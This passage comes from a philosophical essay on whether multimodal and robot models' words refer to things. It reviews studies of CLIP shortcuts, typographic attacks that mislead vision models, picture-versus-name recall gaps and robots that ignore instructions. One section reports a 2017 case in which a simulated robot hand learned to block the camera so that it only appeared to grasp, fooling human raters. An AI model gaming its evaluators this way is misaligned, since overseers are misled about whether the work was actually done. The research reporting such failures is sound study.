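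The comparison is partly helpful, because in both cases the examples fit more than one meaning and the learner has to go beyond them. But the linguist can rule out snow by waiting until the rabbit runs across grass, and Quine's argument is about the meanings that remain after that. Likewise, a single picture of a dumbbell on the floor would show that the arm isn't part of it. Demichelis writes that the classifier may go on confusing wolves with snow if nothing else indicates otherwise, which implies that something else could correct it.

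Training on far more pictures reduces such shortcuts without eliminating them. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected photographs of animals against common and uncommon backgrounds. CLIP models recognised polar bears, for example, less accurately on grass than in snow. Even a large collection of captioned photographs shows polar bears mostly in snow, so the background remains a useful clue. But the models still identified many of the bears on grass, so they had not learned "snow" as the meaning of "polar bear".

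### What a test on new examples can separate

In all these experiments, the learner encounters a word in some situations, and the experimenters test how it applies the word in others. For any candidate meaning *m*, let *E*(*m*) be the set of possible test items the word would apply to if it meant *m*. A test can distinguish *m* from another meaning *m*′ only if some item is in exactly one of *E*(*m*) and *E*(*m*′).

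| Candidate meanings | An item that separates them |
|---|---|
| dogs or mammals | a cat |
| wolves or snow | a wolf on grass |
| dumbbells or dumbbells with arms attached | a dumbbell on the floor |
| dogs or puppies | an adult dog |
| dogs or pictures of dogs | a dog with no picture of one in view |
| rabbits or undetached rabbit parts | none |
| rabbits or rabbit-stages | none |

The upper rows show how images can reduce level-of-kind indeterminacy if they are varied enough. More images of the same sort would not help, since a million pictures of wolves in snow fit the meaning "snow" as well as 20 do. A robot can sometimes produce the variety itself by moving the dumbbell or looking behind the poster.

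No picture or movement would help with the last two rows, because the candidates always occur together. Asking the learner to count wouldn't help either, since Quine's translator could reinterpret "one" and "how many" along with "same".

Even when a test separates two meanings, we still have to decide which applications of the word are mistakes. When the classifier labels a husky in snow "wolf", the same question arises as with the fox that opened the dog flap. On a theory of function, the answer depends on the training, but in those 20 pictures, tracking snow produced as many correct answers as tracking wolves. If the researchers had included wolves on grass, a classifier that tracked snow would have made training errors, and the procedure would have tended to favour states that tracked the animal.

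## How vision and robot models behave when their sources disagree

When every wolf in a set of pictures stands in snow, a classifier's correct answers can't show whether it relies on the animal or the snow. Models that combine text, images and movement present the same problem because these sources usually agree. Researchers therefore make the sources disagree, for example by putting a false label on an object or telling a robot to pick up a different object from the one it practised with.

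### An apple labelled "iPod"

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI studied individual units, or "neurons", in CLIP's image network. Some units responded to photographs of a thing, drawings of it and images of its written name. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the printed word "spider".

The same team found that written words could also mislead CLIP. When they attached a handwritten "iPod" label to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Later models have the same weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that misleading text in the SCAM benchmark lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 per cent on average. Many of these models use CLIP as their image network. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces the errors to particular components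 of that network, and adjusting those components made the models more accurate without further training.

Misleading text can also affect judgements about a whole scene. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) tested two models by inserting false text into photographs of places and asking which country each photograph showed. GPT-4o-mini followed the text 56.8 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 37.7 per cent. When asked whether the text fitted the scene, GPT-4o-mini detected only 13.9 per cent of the conflicts and Gemini 35.2 per cent.

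CLIP's training doesn't clearly settle whether its "iPod" refers only to iPods, in which case CLIP is wrong about the apple labelled "iPod", or also to things labelled "iPod". CLIP was trained to match pictures with their captions, and someone who posts a photograph of such an apple would probably mention the iPod in the caption. "iPod" is therefore a reasonable guess about the caption, even though it is a wrong answer to "What is this?"

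Thinking of a thing is also different from judging that it is present. Someone who reads the word "spider" thinks of spiders without believing that one is on the page. A unit that responds to both spiders and the word might likewise represent spiders as a topic. If so, the iPod error shows that CLIP doesn't reliably distinguish things named in a picture from things shown in it, and explaining the error doesn't require a second referent.

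### Which source wins

If a word refers to the dominant source of the information associated with it, we might hope to find a model's dominant source by seeing which source its answers follow when sources conflict. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested 13 models this way in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*. They gave each model two passages that supported different answers to a question, one as ordinary text and the other as a picture of text. Both passages contradicted the answer the model had given from memory.

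Whether a model followed the text or the image often depended on which came first. When Lee and colleagues reversed the order, eight of the 13 models switched between favouring the text and favouring the image on one set of questions, and six did so on another. They scored each model's preference from −100 (followed only the text) to 100 (followed only the image). On the first set, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored −69 when the image came first and 74 when the text came first. GPT-5.4 favoured the image in both orders, but its score ranged from 2 to 63.

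The images in this experiment showed only text, so it didn't test how the models would weigh a passage about dogs against a photograph of one. The results are evidence against the idea that a model always gives priority to one kind of input. But they show little about reference, because knowing which of two statements a model accepts doesn't establish what the statements are about. Two people can disagree about the population of Paris only if both are talking about the same city. Similarly, the two passages contradict each other only if they are about the same thing, so calling the case a conflict already assumes that they share a referent.

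### Naming Stonehenge and showing it

A model that connects a thing's name with its picture should be able to use what it knows about the thing when given either one. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues tested this in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (EMNLP 2025) with seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families. They wrote two versions of each question, one that named a thing such as Stonehenge and one that referred only to what the image showed.

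A wrong answer to the second version might only mean that the model didn't recognise the picture or didn't know the fact. Ashok and colleagues therefore kept a question only if the model could identify the picture and could answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They also removed questions that the model could answer from an uninformative image, such as random pixels. This left an average of 792 questions for each combination of model and image collection.

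The models answered 84.70 per cent of the questions correctly when the text named the thing, but only 42.05 per cent when they had to rely on the image. The gap was largest for handwritten digits. They answered 98.66 per cent of sums such as "5 + 17" correctly in text, but only 31.28 per cent when a picture replaced the 5, although the models had already identified the digit correctly.

The gap is smaller in some later models. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared 14 vision-language models' answers about pictured things with answers to questions that named the same things. They put the named questions to the language model that each vision-language model was built from, if there was one. Each comparison covered 1,000 questions about things that the vision-language model had correctly identified in pictures.

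| Model | Correct when named | Correct when shown |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, it got 79 per cent right in both conditions.

Venhoff and colleagues found a likely cause of the gap in the LLaVA models. In the original language models, early layers retrieve facts about a named thing. The LLaVA models identify a pictured thing only in later layers, after this retrieval would normally happen. When the researchers copied activity from the original models' early layers into the LLaVA models, they recovered 35 per cent of the difference in accuracy, compared with 16 per cent when they copied it to random positions.

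Recent models that reason before answering still have trouble with pictures, often because they misidentify what is shown. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, gave four such models 1,257 questions about pictured people, places and things. Misidentifying the subject accounted for 76.3 per cent of the errors, and telling the model what it was corrected 84.9 per cent of those. In one example, a model mistook Saints Peter and Paul in a painting for two doctors. Adding a distinctive detail to a model's reasoning, such as the keys that traditionally identify Peter, raised the rate of correct identification by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for a general description of the picture.

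People can also know a thing in two ways without connecting them. Someone might know a great deal about a novelist but fail to recognise her at a party. The philosopher Gottlob Frege discussed a similar case. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone can understand both expressions without knowing this. Frege called the way an expression presents its referent its sense, so the two expressions have different senses but the same referent. *Frege in the (Residual) Stream* (Paperno, 2026) applies Frege's case to language models.

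A model's states for the name "Stonehenge" and for a photograph of it might therefore both be about Stonehenge, even if the model can't pass information between them. The recall gap is weak evidence that the two states refer to different things, but it shows that adding images doesn't automatically give a model a strong connection between words and pictures. The weaker that connection is, the less reason there is to think that camera input determines what the word refers to.

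### What a sentence suggests about how things look

A word's connection to images can depend on the rest of the sentence. For example, "The ranger saw the eagle in the sky" implies that the eagle's wings are spread. In earlier psychological experiments, people read a sentence like this and then judged whether it had mentioned a pictured object. Psychologists reasoned that if people responded faster when the picture matched the implied detail, they had probably inferred what the object looked like.

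In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) adapted these experiments for ImageBind, a model that represents text, images and sounds as vectors in one space. They measured whether a sentence's vector was closer to the vector of a matching picture than to that of a mismatching one. Their materials included 60 sets of sentences and pictures for shape, 24 for orientation and 12 for colour.

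ImageBind was sensitive to shape, as in the eagle example, and to colour, as when a sentence implied that coffee contained milk. It showed no reliable sensitivity to implied size, loudness or orientation, such as the angle of a baseball bat that someone was swinging or holding high. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues found that the models' representations couldn't fully explain people's responses.

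These results suggest that text and images converge on some details of a situation as well as on broad categories. The differences between ImageBind and people don't show that their words refer to different things, though. A blind speaker and a sighted speaker may associate very different sensations with "eagle" and still both refer to eagles. The convergence doesn't rule out images as referents either, because a representation of how eagles look in photographs would also be closer to the matching picture.

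### Which bus?

*RACQUET* (Testoni, Plank and Fernández, 2024) contains 740 questions whose words fit several things in a picture, such as "What color is the bus?" for a photograph of several buses. Of these, 500 are about real photographs, chosen to avoid scenes in which one candidate clearly stands out. The other 240 are about generated pictures and test whether models fall back on social stereotypes.

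Four people answered a sample of 25 questions about the real photographs, and 91 per cent of their answers acknowledged the ambiguity, either by asking which bus the questioner meant or by describing several. GPT-4o acknowledged it in 43.3 per cent of its answers, the highest rate of any model tested. More than 79 per cent of the answers from LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat described one object as if it were the only candidate.

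This is ambiguity rather than indeterminacy, because nobody doubts what "bus" applies to and the person asking could say which bus they mean. The test can still show how a model selects an object when its instructions don't specify which one. When GPT-4o described only one object, it chose the largest or most central one 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 44.5 per cent for a random choice. If a model chose in the same way when learning a new word, it might attach the word to the most prominent object in the scene, even if its teacher meant a different one.

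A model can register the alternatives and still give a confident answer. When Testoni and colleagues told GPT-4o to explain its reasoning, 69 per cent of its responses mentioned several candidates somewhere, but its final answers rarely acknowledged the ambiguity.

Vague descriptions cause a different problem. In *Dealing with Semantic Underspecification in Multimodal NLP*, Pezzelle (2023) compared CLIP's scores for true captions with different amounts of detail. For one photograph, "The woman is standing above the two packed suitcases" scored 0.86. Changing "woman" to "person" reduced the score to 0.76, and "They are doing something here" scored 0.46. Pezzelle then compared this last caption with ten detailed captions from other pictures. For 82 of 100 images, at least one of the unrelated captions scored higher than the vague but true one.

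CLIP's scores are a poor guide to how broad a kind a word refers to. A picture of Rex may get a higher score with "dog" than with "mammal" just because "dog" is closer to the captions that people usually write, so the difference doesn't show that CLIP's "mammal" excludes dogs.

### A hand that only seemed to grasp

A robot can test what something is by moving, but it learns from its movements only through whatever measures their success. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips looked closer to the intended behaviour. In one task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers dealt with this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

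The hand could move, but its reward depended on how the movement looked to people. From that camera angle, false grasps looked as good as real ones, so training didn't favour states that tracked real grasping. The added lines helped because they made false and real grasps look different to those people.

Many current vision-language-action models instead learn by copying demonstrations, which has a similar weakness. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as moving groceries into a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test scenes differ from the training scenes only slightly, in where the objects start. Models can score over 90 per cent on such tests by repeating familiar movements.

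Zhou and colleagues gave a robot the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they replaced the bottle of dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the empty space where the bottle usually stood. When they put the bottle back and replaced the instruction with "xxx", it made almost the same movements as before. In a larger test of OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, moving the objects often reduced success to zero, although π0.5 still succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts in one group of tasks.

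This was possible because the bottle stood in nearly the same place in every demonstration, so moving towards that place worked as well as finding the bottle.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Rewriting the instructions reduced success by an average of 25.3 percentage points, less than almost any other change. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1 to 81.5 per cent. But it did about as well on one group of tasks when the instruction was blank, so the smaller drop may not mean that the models understood the new wordings. When Fei and colleagues told the models to pick up a different object in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the robots often performed the original task instead.

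### What the robot touches

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes, each with a different target from the one the robot had practised with. They recorded whether the robot touched the new target, the old one or both in each attempt. This is more informative about its response to the instruction than success alone.

| Model | Touched the object in the instruction | Touched the object from training |
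|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% |

π0.5 still completed 51.7 per cent of the standard LIBERO tasks without instructions, compared with 96.9 per cent with them.

The words did have some effect. When Fang and colleagues removed the practised object from one group of scenes, π0.5 touched the object named in the instruction 68.5 per cent of the time, up from 39.3 per cent. With fewer objects on the table, it was more likely to touch the right one by accident, but it also completed more than twice as many of the tasks. The practised object had probably been masking some ability to follow the instruction.

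In another experiment, the team compared the movements a model produced with and without the instruction, then exaggerated the difference. The best version of this method raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the right object from 30.8 to 46.3 per cent across all 50 tasks.

More recent models do better on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent overall and 91.2 per cent when the instructions are changed, and π0.5 is only 2.1 points behind overall. But these changes reword the instruction and keep the task the same, so a high score doesn't by itself show that a model would find a different object if the instruction named one.

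*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 93,800 runs, with changes that included ambiguous instructions, distracting words and blocked views. π0.5's success rate fell from 97.00 per cent in normal conditions to 62.68 per cent across all the changes. Even the mildest distracting instructions made OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA fail almost every time, while the other five models kept roughly 60 to 73 per cent of their usual success rate.

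OpenVLA-OFT can succeed at some tasks with a blank instruction and fail at almost all of them when the instruction contains distracting words. Its movements depend on the words it receives, but not necessarily on what those words refer to.

These results support the view that a body affects what words refer to only under further conditions. When a robot moves in the same way for "salad dressing" and "xxx", its success can't have given the phrase a new connection to the bottle. The phrase may still refer to salad dressing because the model learned it from human text. The results for π0.5 are less clear, since its instructions do influence which object it touches. All these tests used models with public weights and did not include Google's Gemini Robotics, so they don't show how it would respond to the same changes.

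### Whether one internal state serves every route

Researchers also examine the network's activity, because behaviour doesn't reveal whether a model uses the same internal state for a picture of a dog and the word "dog". In a 2026 talk, Paperno reviews evidence that this activity contains information about word forms, concepts and particular referents. For example, one pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to images of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages.

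Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from a network's activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about that property, but the model might not use it. Researchers therefore also change the activity and check whether the model's output changes as expected.

Paperno describes a study with Yingjin Song and Albert Gatt that used both methods on three vision-language models. The researchers asked the models questions such as "Is the red circle left of the blue square?" The answer should reverse if the two shapes swap places in the scene. It should also reverse if only the wording of the question changes, to "Is the blue square left of the red circle?"

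The team found one pattern of activity for an object's position and another for its role in the question. Changing the position pattern at the words that named the objects reversed the model's judgement in up to 94 per cent of cases, with the image and question unchanged. Random changes had much weaker effects. The model's internal state at each of these words therefore carried information about a particular object that the word itself doesn't express.

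Training on images may also affect how a model handles text. In one comparison that replaced the images with written descriptions, LLaVA answered 66.1 per cent of the questions correctly, while the language model it was built from answered 47.3 per cent. Paperno speculates that learning from images made the model better at keeping track of relevant information, even when it receives only text. The additional training could also have helped in other ways, and the study covered only four spatial relations.

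Venhoff and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B retrieved facts using similar groups of components whether the input named a thing or showed it. When shown a picture, the LLaVA models used only some of the components they used for names. Extensive image training may explain the difference, because Gemma learned from images and text together and Qwen trained heavily on images after its language training.

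Dretske's argument that a representation is about the object rather than the signal relied on several routes that had the object in common. A model's words and pictures may not be independent routes, even when they agree. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) presents evidence that models use visual details much better when they can attach a word to them. If a model interprets pictures by first finding words for them, this agreement may partly reflect how people use the words.

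### A mistake about one thing, or a sign of two?

Each conflict allows at least two interpretations.

| What happens | With the usual referent | With a different or additional referent |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP labels an apple "iPod" | "iPod" refers to iPods, and CLIP is mistaken | "iPod" also applies to things labelled "iPod", and CLIP is right |
| A model recalls facts about Stonehenge from its name but not its picture | Both states are about Stonehenge, but the model doesn't connect them | The name is about Stonehenge, and the visual state is about a kind of image |
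| A robot told to fetch salad dressing grasps soup | The phrase refers to dressing, and the robot is mistaken or ignores it | The phrase refers to whatever stands in a certain place |

More tests can make some interpretations less plausible. If the robot also goes to the usual place when the instruction is "xxx", the phrase "salad dressing" isn't guiding its movement, so we have little reason to think the phrase refers to the thing in that place. If CLIP answered "iPod" for every object with that label and never for an unlabelled iPod, it would be harder to argue that the word refers to iPods. But CLIP can recognise unlabelled objects too, so we can still say either that "iPod" refers only to iPods and CLIP makes mistakes, or that it also refers to objects labelled "iPod" and CLIP is correct.

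A shared internal state doesn't settle what a word refers to either. A state that responds to photographs of dogs, drawings of dogs and the written word "dog" might represent dogs, the topic of dogs or whatever people call a dog. Separate states can also represent the same thing, just as a person can think of Venus as the morning star or as the evening star.

We need a theory of reference to decide whether CLIP is mistaken when it classifies an apple with an "iPod" label as an iPod. If CLIP inherits the word "iPod" from the people who wrote its captions, the word refers to iPods and the answer is wrong. If the word's referent depends on what training selected CLIP's states to track, the answer may be right, because a label reading "iPod" often helps to predict the caption.
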